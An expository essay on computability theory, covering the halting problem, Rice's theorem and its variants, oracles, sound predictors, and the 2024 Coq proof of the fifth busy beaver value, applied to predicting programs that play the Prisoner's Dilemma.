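# Computability limits on predicting other agents: the halting problem, Rice's theorem, restricted machines and finite computers

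## What does it mean to predict a program?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. It dates from the 1930s, when logicians first defined mechanical procedures exactly and used the definitions to prove that some clearly stated problems have no mechanical solution. Many of these problems are about what a given program will do, so they bear on predicting agents. An agent here is a program that receives an input (a situation, or a history of play) and returns an action. The program fully specifies the agent's response to every input, but whether a careful reader of the program can tell what the agent will do depends a good deal on exactly what the reader wants to know.

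One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect against a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The usual figures, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

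| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row earns more by defecting whatever Column does (5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if Column defects), and the same holds for Column. If both players reason this way, they earn 1 each, but they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Some definitions also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs. These payoffs meet that condition, since mutual cooperation earns each player 3, while taking turns exploiting each other earns an average of 2.5. In the one-shot game the players meet only once, so neither can punish or repay the other in a later round.

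Now let the players be programs, and let each receive the text of the other's program before it moves. Here is one such agent, which I will call Probe only in the sense that its first line does:

```
def probe(opponent):
    run = start(opponent, ALWAYS_C)
    while not finished(run):
        run = next_step(run)
    if answer(run) == "C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

ALWAYS_C is the text of a one-line program that returns C for any input. Probe simulates the opponent's play against ALWAYS_C, one step at a time, until the simulation finishes. Then it copies the result, treating any answer other than C as a defection.

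A reader of this code might want to know Probe's move against one particular opponent. Against ALWAYS_D, the program that always defects, the simulation returns D, so Probe defects. Against a copy of itself, Probe simulates Probe facing ALWAYS_C, and that simulated Probe simulates ALWAYS_C facing ALWAYS_C. The innermost program returns C and each Probe returns the same move, so the two copies cooperate and earn 3 each.

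A more ambitious reader would ask about every opponent at once, for instance whether any opponent can exploit Probe. One can: a program that compares its input with the text of ALWAYS_C, cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. It earns 5 and Probe earns 0. (The argument for defection does not carry over to the choice of a program to send against Probe, incidentally. It assumes that the other player's move stays the same whichever move one picks, and Probe's move depends on the program it meets. ALWAYS_D earns 1 against it and ALWAYS_C earns 3.)

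A reader might also want to know whether Probe answers at all. If the opponent loops forever when it faces ALWAYS_C, so does Probe. This is sometimes hard to predict. For example, an opponent might ignore its input and search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, returning C if it finds one. Probe answers this opponent only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false. Finally, a reader might care less about Probe's moves than about how it works inside, for example whether it simulates its opponents or looks them up in a table.

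### Turing machines and the universal machine

Any general claim about what can be learned by reading a program needs a definition of "program" that does not depend on one programming language. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) supplied the standard one. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape of squares, each of them blank or marked with one symbol from a finite list. It scans one square at a time. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a rule fixes which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. In the modern version, the machine stops when it enters a special halting state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of a two-state machine that prints 010101... forever. In one state it writes 0, moves right and switches to the other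 state, where it writes 1, moves right and switches back.

A Turing machine's configuration consists of the contents of its tape, the position of the scanned square and its current state. Each configuration determines the next, so the program and the starting tape determine everything the machine will do. The same is true of an agent that draws random numbers, provided the draws count as part of its input. The difficulty of predicting a Turing machine therefore doesn't come from chance or hidden information.

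The Turing machine model allows unlimited memory and time so that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no function counts as uncomputable merely because there isn't enough memory to compute it. If no Turing machine can compute a function, no computer that anyone could build can compute it either. But a function that some Turing machine can compute may still need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

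Since a machine's rules form a finite text, another machine can have that text on its tape. Turing showed how to encode any table of rules as a string of letters, and the letters as a single whole number. He then described a universal machine that can simulate any other. One stretch of its tape holds the rules of the machine it simulates, and another holds a growing record of that machine's configurations. At each step it takes the latest configuration, finds the rule that applies, and writes the next configuration. A textbook chapter, *Universality and uncomputability* (2019), states the result as U(M, x) = M(x). Given the text of a machine M and an input x, the universal machine U returns what M returns on x, and if M never halts on x, neither does U. The chapter's interpreter takes fewer than twenty lines of Python. U can run machines with many more states than it has. The loop in Probe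 is an interpreter of this kind, which is why such a short agent can simulate far more complicated opponents.

According to the Church-Turing thesis, some Turing machine can compute whatever an effective, or mechanical, method can. If that is right, a proof that no Turing machine can make some prediction shows that no other mechanical method can make it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, and can be followed by a person with only paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion. Turing conceded that all arguments for it must be, at bottom, "appeals to intuition", but the arguments are good. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a very different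 definition, which proved to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's. Turing also analysed what a person does when calculating by rote, and matched each elementary operation to a move of a machine. Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory and seems to have been convinced only after he saw Turing's analysis. The thesis concerns what a method can compute, not how or how fast, and it leaves open whether human insight could achieve something that no rote method can.

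### Kinds of question about an agent

A predictor is a procedure that takes an agent's program and an input and must state what the agent will do. How much a predictor can do depends on the kind of question it must answer.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm always halts with the right answer on every instance. "Does this agent's text contain the word *while*?" is decidable because an algorithm can search the text. "Does Probe return C to this opponent within 100 steps?" is also decidable because an algorithm can run Probe for 100 steps and check. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm works for all instances. For any one instance, such as Probe against a particular opponent, there is still a one-line program that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows whether that answer is yes or no.

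Without the limit of 100 steps, the question "Does Probe return C to this opponent?" is only semi-decidable. An algorithm can confirm every yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. The obvious algorithm is to run Probe and answer yes if it returns C and no if it returns D. But if Probe has returned nothing after a million steps, the observer cannot tell whether the opponent is about to finish or never will. The next section discusses the proof that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

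A program is total if it halts on every input. ALWAYS_C is total and Probe is not. A variant of Probe that gave up after a thousand steps and defected would be total, but it would defect against some slow cooperators. Watching an agent run cannot establish whether it is total, because confirming that it always halts would take infinitely many runs, and confirming that it sometimes doesn't would mean watching a single run forever.

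The remaining distinction is between what a program does and how it does it. Hendrickson, in *Rice's Theorem*, distinguishes a program from the partial function it computes, which maps inputs to outputs and is undefined where the program runs forever. Many different programs can compute the same function. A behavioural property, such as "returns C to ALWAYS_D", depends only on the function, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. Behavioural properties are also called "semantic" or "extensional".

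"Contains a loop" is not a behavioural property. Adding a loop that counts to ten before ALWAYS_C returns C changes the program's text but not its behaviour. Hendrickson's example of a non-behavioural property is "has fewer than 100 lines", which anyone can check by counting. "Finishes within 100 steps" is not behavioural either, although it concerns how the program runs and not its text. If the added loop counts to a million, the program still returns C to everyone, but it takes more than 100 steps. Whether a program finishes within 100 steps on every input is decidable, because a Turing machine can scan only a limited stretch of its tape in 100 steps, which leaves a finite number of cases to try.

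People who worry about an agent mostly worry about its behaviour, and Rice's theorem, also covered in the next section, limits what can be decided about behaviour. A program's text can still provide evidence about what it will do. For example, a program with no loops, backward jumps, or calls to itself or other programs is certain to halt, though many programs with loops halt too.

### Three ways to predict

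The most direct way to predict an agent is to run its program on the given input. A universal machine can do this for any agent. If the run finishes, the prediction is right. But each run covers only one input, and an unfinished run gives no prediction.

One can instead predict a program by reasoning about its text. Reading ALWAYS_C is enough to see that it cooperates with every opponent. We can also tell from the rules of the machine that prints 010101 that it never stops, because none of them leads to a halting state, whereas no amount of running it would establish this. A finite argument can therefore cover infinitely many inputs and endless runs. But one has to find the argument, and for the opponent that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that means settling the conjecture.

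The third way is to extrapolate from past actions, as people do with one another. This requires no access to the code, but it gives no guarantee. A program that has cooperated for fifty rounds might always cooperate, or it might count the rounds and defect in the fifty-first. If Probe has met only cooperators, its record doesn't show how it treats a defector. What follows is mainly about the other two ways, running the program and reasoning about its text, which both start from the code.

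For either of them, one can ask whether a single predictor could take any agent and any input and always return the right answer. The classical theorems address this question, and the answer may change if one restricts the agents or lets the predictor sometimes decline to answer.

How much computation a prediction method needs is a separate question from whether it works. An agent that always halts can be predicted in principle by running it to the end, but the prediction is useless if the run takes longer than anyone can wait.

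It also matters whether the agent can react to the prediction. A program that receives a forecast of its own move and returns the opposite is a few lines long and always halts, yet every forecast it receives is wrong. A predictor can still work out the move correctly from the code if it doesn't show the program the result. The perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, raises the same question.

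## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove?

The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. If the program does stop, running it will eventually show this, so the problem is semi-decidable. But it is undecidable, because no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every input.

The usual proof starts by supposing that someone offers a halting-checker, `halts(p, x)`, which always returns True or False and is supposedly always right. Anyone who has the checker's code can then write this program:

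```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop_forever()
    return "C"
```

Contrary takes the text of a program p and uses the checker to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. If p would halt, Contrary loops forever, and if p would not halt, Contrary halts.

When Contrary runs on its own text, the checker must return True or False for whether that run halts. If it returns True, Contrary enters the loop and never halts. If it returns False, Contrary returns C and halts. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker is always right.

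Contrary is an ordinary program, only a few lines longer than the checker it contains. We can also tell what it does. If the checker returns True, Contrary runs forever, and if the checker never returns an answer, Contrary doesn't halt either. We could add a line to the checker that gives the right answer for this particular program, but the improved checker would then fail on a new Contrary built from the improved code. So for each method, the proof produces a program that the method fails on, rather than one program that every method fails on.

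Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text, and Contrary reverses every one of them. Contrary therefore differs from every row in at least one cell. But if the checker existed, Contrary would be a program and would have to match one of the rows, which is a contradiction.

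Hamkins and Nenu (2024) observe in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the argument works for essentially any notion of computation, as long as the programs and the checker both use that notion. They also point out that the difficult cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves, as a search through ever larger numbers may do. If a program halts, simulating it eventually reveals this. Simulation also reveals when a program is caught in a repeating loop, because a machine that returns to an earlier configuration must repeat the same steps.

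Probe, the agent that copies the move its opponent makes against ALWAYS_C, shows how the result applies to agents. For any program p and input x, we can build an opponent that ignores its own input, runs p on x to the end and then returns C. Probe cooperates with this opponent if p halts on x, and otherwise never answers. An algorithm that could always tell whether Probe cooperates would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists, even though Probe has only seven lines and a reader can understand all of them. This is a proof by reduction, which turns every halting question into another kind of question, here one about Probe, so that any method for answering the new questions would also solve the halting problem.

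### The 1936 version of the argument

Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither this proof nor the halting problem, although textbooks usually credit the proof to it. The machines in Turing's paper are meant to print the digits of a number forever, so they are not supposed to halt. Turing called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" otherwise, and proved that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free.

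His proof also supposes that such a machine exists. One could then build a machine H that goes through the whole numbers in order, keeps those that encode circle-free machines, and prints the first digit of the first machine it keeps, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so H is circle-free. But H must eventually come to the number that encodes H. Its instructions then amount to "find the next digit of H by finding the next digit of H", and it never prints another digit. So H is circular, which is a contradiction. Turing knew of a shorter proof, in which the machine reverses each digit and so prints a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list. He avoided it because it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

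Turing then proved that no machine can decide whether another machine ever prints the symbol 0. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem and regard it as the halting problem under another name, since printing a special symbol can serve as the signal to stop. They consider it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" that halting is undecidable. The self-referential proof appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book.

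### Rice's theorem

Whether a program halts is only one of many questions about its behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his doctoral thesis of 1951, at Syracuse University, that the others are no easier to decide. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, published the result. In its modern form the theorem has four hypotheses:

1. The programs in question are all the programs of a general-purpose language. Between them they compute every partial computable function, including functions that are undefined on some or all inputs.
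2. The property in question is behavioural: if two programs compute the same partial function, either both have the property or both lack it.
3. The property is non-trivial: at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.
4. A decider for the property must halt on every program and must never give a wrong answer.

The theorem is that if the first three hypotheses hold, no decider of the kind described in the fourth exists.

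Take the property "cooperates on every input". It is behavioural, and it is non-trivial because ALWAYS_C has it and ALWAYS_D lacks it. Suppose that `always_cooperates` were a decider for it. To find out whether some program p halts on some input x, write the following program, with the texts of p and x filled in:

```
def t(situation):
    run(p, x)
    return "C"
```

The first line of `t` runs p on x and throws away the result. If p halts on x, `t` then returns C, so it cooperates on every input. If p doesn't halt on x, `t` never gets past its first line and cooperates on no input. The decider's answer for `t` is therefore also the answer to whether p halts on x. We can get this answer without running `t`, by passing its text to the decider, which by assumption always halts. But this would solve the halting problem, so the decider cannot exist.

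The same construction works for every property that meets the hypotheses. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose first that LOOP lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program g has it. Let `t` run p on x and then run g on `t`'s own input. If p halts on x, `t` computes the same function as g. If not, it computes the same function as LOOP. Because the property is behavioural, `t` has it in the first case and lacks it in the second, so we could again use a decider for the property to determine whether p halts on x. If LOOP has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead. For example, LOOP "never defects" because it never answers, so the argument applies to "defects at least once". Swapping the answers of a decider for either property would give a decider for the other.

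Rice's theorem limits what a perfect method for all programs can do. A set of University of Bristol course notes summarizes it as showing that telling what a program does from its source code is either trivial or impossible. Attempts to understand a particular program can still succeed, as Rice noted in 1953: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### A proof by self-reference

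Another proof of Rice's theorem uses Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can always obtain its own text and compute with it. Kleene published the theorem in 1938, and its statement and complete proof took up the last two lines of a section, as Moschovakis notes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. Let S(t, a) be the text of a program that runs t with a fixed as its first input. Let e be a program that takes a text t and an input x, computes the text S(t, t), and then does any chosen computation with that text and x. The program S(e, e) runs e with t = e, so it computes S(e, e), its own text. To prove Rice's theorem, let a program obtain its own text in this way and pass it to the supposed decider. If the decider outputs that the program has the property, the program then behaves like some program that lacks it, and if the decider outputs no, like some program that has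 it, so the decider is wrong in both cases.

If the property is "cooperates on every input", the self-referential program can defect when the decider answers yes and cooperate when it answers no. This program halts on every input if the decider does, so the result does not depend on programs that run forever.

An agent that plays a repeated game illustrates this point without self-reference. The agent's input is the history of play, p is again an arbitrary program, and x is an arbitrary input to p.

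```
def sleeper(history):
    if halts_within(p, x, len(history)):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

In each round, Sleeper runs program p on input x for as many steps as there have been rounds. Sleeper defects if p has halted by then and cooperates otherwise. It always answers, and anyone can work out its move in round fifty by running it. But it defects in some round if and only if p halts on x, so no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it ever defects, even if we know that the agent always answers.

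Rice proved a general result of this kind in the same paper. His original theorem is about the set of outputs a program produces over all its inputs. He showed that non-trivial properties of this set stay undecidable for total programs, and even for primitive recursive programs, in which every loop has a limit computed before the loop starts. Some other behavioural properties become decidable for total programs. For example, if an agent is certain to halt, one can find out whether it returns C to ALWAYS_D by running it. A later theorem by Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Tseitin implies that a behavioural property of total programs is decidable only if, for each program, finitely many of its answers settle whether it has the property.

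### Which properties can an algorithm confirm?

Rice's theorem rules out deciders, but an algorithm that may run forever when the answer is "no" can still confirm some properties, such as that an agent defects at least once. The algorithm runs the agent for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This schedule eventually reaches every step of every run, so if the agent ever defects, the algorithm finds the defection and stops.

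No algorithm can do the same for "never defects". If one could, we could run it alongside the search for a defection. One of the two would eventually stop, giving us a decider, which Rice's theorem rules out.

The Rice-Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, generalises this. A finite part of an agent's behaviour can be written as a finite table of inputs and outputs. Such a table is the complete behaviour of some program, which looks up its input in the table and runs forever if the input isn't there. The theorem states that if a behavioural property is semi-decidable, a program has it exactly when some finite part of the program's behaviour has it.

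"Defects at least once" passes this test, because a table with a single defection has the property and so does every program whose behaviour includes that table. "Never defects" fails because the empty table contains no defections and is part of every program's behaviour. If the property were semi-decidable, every program would therefore have it, but ALWAYS_D does not.

"Cooperates on every input" fails to be semi-decidable for a different reason. ALWAYS_C has this property, but no finite table does, because a finite table leaves out infinitely many inputs. The negation, "fails to cooperate on some input", isn't semi-decidable either, because the empty table has that property and is part of the behaviour of ALWAYS_C, which lacks it. Finding one defection is enough to show that an agent doesn't always cooperate, but an agent can also fail to cooperate by never answering, and no general method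 can confirm that.

The proof is another reduction. Suppose that a program f has a semi-decidable property but no finite part of its behaviour does. Given a program p and an input x, we can construct a program g that, on the nth possible input, first runs p on x for n steps. If p has stopped by then, g loops forever; otherwise it does what f does. If p never halts on x, g behaves exactly like f and has the property. If p does halt, g halts on only finitely many inputs, with the same outputs as f, and so lacks the property. An algorithm that confirms the property would therefore confirm that p never halts on x. Simulation can confirm that p does halt, so running the two in parallel would solve the halting problem.

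We must still rule out a finite table that has the property while a program f, whose behaviour includes the table, lacks it. This time, we write a program that looks up its input in the table and, in parallel, runs p on x and then does what f does. It returns whichever answer comes first. The program behaves like the table if p never halts on x, and like f if p halts. Confirming that the program has the property would again confirm that p never halts on x.

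Rice had conjectured a version of this for sets of outputs. His method for confirming a property was to make a computable list of finite sets, which he called a "key array", run the program, and answer yes as soon as its outputs include every member of one of these sets. He thought no procedure for confirming such properties could be more general.

### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. One way to compare them is to ask what a program could work out if it had a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given ordinary program halts on a given input. No one can build such a device. Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) introduced machines that can consult an oracle in the middle of a computation.

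| Question about a program | Can an algorithm confirm every "yes"? | Can an algorithm confirm every "no"? | Does a halting oracle settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on this input? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it defect at least once? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it halt on every input? | No | No | No |
| Does it behave the same as this other program? | No | No | No |

The oracle answers the first question by definition. It also answers the second, because the search for a defection is a program and the oracle can determine whether that program halts. It would settle Goldbach's conjecture in the same way.

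A program halts on a given input if *there is* a number of steps after which it stops. It halts on every input if *for every* input *there is* such a number. A halting oracle can check any one input, but checking them all this way would take infinitely many questions. For example, a program might take a number n and search for a pair of primes above n that differ by two. It halts on every input only if there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved.

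No cleverer use of the oracle works for every program. The first step in proving this is to show that machines with a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own. Suppose one of these machines could decide whether machines of its own kind halt. We could then build a Contrary that contains this checker and also has the oracle, and the checker would fail on it as before.

The second step links this new halting problem to the question of whether ordinary programs are total. Let M be a machine with a halting oracle and let x be an input. If M halts on x, someone could write a complete record of the run, listing every step, every question to the oracle and every answer. Where the answer was "this program halts", the record also gives the number of steps the program takes. An ordinary program can check that the steps follow M's rules and that each program said to halt does so in the stated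 number of steps. It cannot confirm an answer of "this program never halts", but it can run that program, and if the program halts, the record is wrong.

Let R be an ordinary program that takes any proposed record as its input and halts only if it finds a mistake. If M halts on x, a correct record exists and R runs forever on it, so R isn't total. If M doesn't halt on x, every proposed record contains a mistake, so R halts on every input and is total. Deciding whether R is total would therefore decide whether M halts on x. The first step showed that a halting oracle isn't enough to decide which machines with a halting oracle halt, so it isn't enough to decide which ordinary programs are total either.

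Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is exactly as hard as deciding whether one program is total. A program p is total if and only if "run p on the input, then return C" is equivalent to ALWAYS_C, so a method for deciding equivalence also decides totality. Conversely, given two programs, one can write a third that takes an input and a number of steps, and runs both programs on that input for that many steps. If neither has finished by then, the third program halts. Otherwise, it keeps running them and halts only if both finish with the same output. The third program is total if and only if the original two are equivalent.

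The problem Turing proved undecidable in 1936, determining which machines print infinitely many digits, is also at this level. Hamkins and Nenu note that it is equivalent to the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle, so it is strictly harder than the ordinary halting problem. Proving a harder problem undecidable is a weaker result, so Turing's first theorem was weaker than the undecidability of the halting problem, which people usually attribute to him.

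A stronger oracle, which decides whether machines with a halting oracle halt, would decide which programs halt on every input and which are equivalent. But it couldn't decide whether machines that use it halt. The same argument applies to each stronger oracle, so the sequence of oracles has no end.

### Running time

Running time is not a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem does not cover it. Some questions about running time are still undecidable, but their undecidability needs a separate proof.

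Computer scientists often ask whether a program runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the length of its input. The following agent shows that no algorithm can decide this for all programs:

```
def t(situation):
    n = len(situation)
    if halts_within(p, x, n):
        count_to(2 ** n)
    return "C"
```

If p never halts on x, the agent only simulates n steps of p before it returns C, which takes polynomial time. If p halts on x, the agent also counts to 2ⁿ on every sufficiently long input, which takes exponential time. A program that could decide whether an agent runs in polynomial time would therefore solve the halting problem. The agent returns C on every input in both cases, so its behavioural properties are the same whether or not p halts.

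In 2008, Andrea Asperti proved versions of Rice's theorem and the Rice-Shapiro theorem for properties that two programs must share if they have the same behaviour and their running times grow at the same rate (described in Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022). Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, proved a more general theorem about ways of sorting programs into classes, which yields results about both time and memory use with little extra work.

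### Dropping the hypotheses

The conclusion of Rice's theorem can fail if any one of its hypotheses does. If the programs come from a sufficiently restricted class, such as machines with a fixed number of configurations, an algorithm can decide many properties of their behaviour. If the property isn't behavioural, it may be decidable, like "has fewer than 100 lines", or undecidable, like "runs in polynomial time". If the property is trivial, a decider can give the same answer for every program without reading it. If the decider is allowed to run forever, it can still confirm some properties. If it may decline to answer, it can be right whenever it does answer, and if it may make mistakes, it can be right about most of the programs it is given in practice.

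## Why can many particular programs still be predicted?

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed a step common to many arguments, that an agent A with the source code of agent B can analyse it to find out whether B has property X. In one such argument, an agent blackmails another after learning from its code how it makes decisions. The post argued that, by Rice's theorem, no A can do this reliably for an arbitrary B if X is non-trivial. It added that two copies of the same program would be no better off, and that an agent could not even establish such facts about itself. Because the step was so common, the author suspected a mistake somewhere and asked readers to find it.

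One small problem is that Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties, and how an agent makes its decisions may be a fact about its inner workings. More importantly, as the replies pointed out, Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but A needs the right answer about only one. The program `return 0` obviously halts, although the halting problem is undecidable. Another reader added that the argument proves too much, since it would imply that nobody can establish any property of any program.

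The disagreement is about the order of two quantifiers. Rice's theorem establishes that for every method there is a program on which the method fails. The post's argument requires a single program on which every method fails. No such program exists for yes-or-no questions, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is correct for any one agent. For a hundred agents, a table of a hundred answers is enough. Undecidability therefore applies only to infinite collections of programs.

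The post's argument does hold against opponents who know the method. Someone who has A's code can write a B on which A's analysis fails, just as Contrary defeats the checker it contains. But if B's author wasn't trying to do this, B may be easy to analyze. A copy of A may be easy to analyze too. For example, a few lines of reasoning show that two copies of Probe cooperate.

### Unprovable non-halting

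A correct answer about whether a single program halts is of little use to someone who can't tell that it is correct. Running a program that halts eventually proves that it halts, but we need some other proof that a program never halts, and no single proof system can prove this in every case. Suppose one could, that it proved only truths, and that an algorithm could list its theorems. We could then run any program while searching the list for a proof that it never halts. One of the two would eventually succeed, so this would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

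Pascal Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a program that never halts, although a particular consistent proof system cannot prove it. Let T be a proof system, such as ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Let M be a program that lists the theorems of T and halts if it finds the theorem "M never halts". (M can refer to its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem.) If M halted, T would prove that M never halts. But T would also prove that M halts, because M's finite run can be verified step by step in T, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, M never halts and T cannot prove this. The argument works for any consistent system that can verify finite computations and whose theorems a program can list.

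The same gap affects claims about agents. Sleeper is the agent that defects once its hidden program p has halted. If p is M, Sleeper cooperates in every round, but T cannot prove this. T can still prove what Sleeper does in any particular round, such as round fifty, because a proof can trace the computation up to that round.

We have just shown that M never halts if T is consistent, so a system that adds "T is consistent" to the axioms of T can prove that M never halts, although the larger system will have its own version of M. The quantifiers again come in the weaker order, because every system has some non-halting program that it can't prove never halts, but each such program can be proved non-halting in some other system.

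### Predictors that may answer "don't know"

A sound predictor may return "don't know", but its predictions are never wrong, and the diagonal argument doesn't change that. Suppose we build Contrary from a sound halting-checker and add a line that returns C whenever the checker returns "don't know". If the checker answered that Contrary halts on its own text, Contrary would loop forever, and if it answered that Contrary never halts, Contrary would halt. Both answers would be wrong, so the checker returns "don't know" and Contrary returns C. We can therefore work out that Contrary halts, even though this checker can't.

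A predictor that always answers "don't know" is sound, so how useful a sound predictor is depends on how often it gives a definite answer for programs people care about.

One way to make sure a program halts is to write it in a language whose type system guarantees termination. A type system is a set of rules that a program must satisfy before it can run, for example that it never adds a number to a word. As one reply to the LessWrong post noted, every program that passes the checks in Coq (now renamed Rocq) halts, and so does every program that passes in Idris when the programmer asks for the termination check. Coq's main termination rule is that a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. An agent that deals with the latest round of a history and then calls itself on the earlier rounds passes, because each call gets a shorter history and the calls must therefore end.

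Coq's termination checker also rejects many programs that do halt. Quicksort, a common sorting method, divides a list into small and large items and calls itself on both parts. It always finishes, because each part is shorter than the list. But the parts are new lists rather than pieces of the original, so Coq rejects quicksort unless the programmer adds a proof that the lists get shorter.

Termination provers take ordinary programs and search automatically for a proof that they halt. They look for a quantity that falls on each pass through a loop and can't fall forever, such as a whole number that never goes below zero. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, until the remainder is zero. The second number falls each time, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the algorithm halts.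 The programmer has less to do than in Coq, but may not get an answer. Consider a loop that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. According to the Collatz conjecture, this loop stops from every positive starting number, but nobody has found a proof, and a termination prover will probably fail to find one too.

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact values in a program with sets that are certain to contain them. The simplest version uses intervals. Consider this agent:

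```
def capped(history):
    n = min(len(history), 10)
    score = 2 * n + 1
    if score > 30:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The length of a history can be any whole number from 0 upwards, so n lies between 0 and 10, and `score` lies between 1 and 21. Because `score` never exceeds 30, reading the code once shows that the agent never defects on any of the infinitely many possible histories.

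Abstract interpretation gives up precision. If the test were `score == 4`, the agent would still never defect, because `score` is always odd. But 4 lies between 1 and 21, so the analysis cannot rule out defection. An analysis that also tracked odd and even numbers would avoid this false alarm, but other programs would still cause false alarms. Loops require further approximation. If a variable goes up by one on each pass, its interval keeps growing, so the analysis eventually replaces the upper bound with infinity to make sure it finishes.

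### Every machine with five states

The best-documented attempt to predict every program of a given size also relies on sound predictors. It concerns the busy beaver function S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knows S(n) can predict whether such a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it is still running, it will run forever. Therefore, no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, but people can still work out individual values. S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21, and Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that S(4) is 107.

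In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the most steps a five-state machine could take before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is. Their online collaboration began in 2022, and most contributors had no academic affiliation. A contributor known as mxdys finished the proof in 2024 in Coq, which can check proofs as well as run programs.

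There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write the rules of a five-state machine, but many differ only in the names of the states or in rules the machine never uses. The proof starts with a machine that has no rules and runs it until it reaches a step where the rule is missing. It then creates a new machine for each way of filling in that rule, and repeats the process with each of these. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Whether a machine ever uses a given rule is a kind of halting question, so nobody could know this total for certain until the proof was complete.

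Each machine then goes through a series of programs that return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The collaboration calls these deciders, although in the usual terminology they are sound predictors. This is roughly how the machines fell:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| Abstract interpretation: short patterns on the tape | 6,005,142 |
| Abstract interpretation: repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
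| Abstract interpretation: finite automata | 23 |
| Abstract interpretation: weighted automata | 17 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 |

The loop detector determined whether the machine halts in almost 97% of cases. It simulates each machine for a limited number of steps and checks whether it has halted or begun to repeat itself, including by repeating the same pattern further and further along the tape.

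The abstract interpretation methods look for a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. Like the interval in the earlier example, the set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, but it is easier to reason about than the exact list of those it does reach. For 40 machines, people or programs had found the set in advance, and Coq only checked it.

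Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had singled out all of them in 2003. Ten belong to two families of five. Machines in the first family keep three numbers in a fixed relation and would halt if the relation broke. Machines in the second run two binary counters and would halt if one overflowed at the wrong moment. The other three don't fit either family. Skelet #1 enters a loop only after about 5.42 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would halt if the counters got out of sync. Skelet #17, the last to be solved, repeatedly transforms a list of numbers and would halt if the first two were zero and the rest all even. Its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

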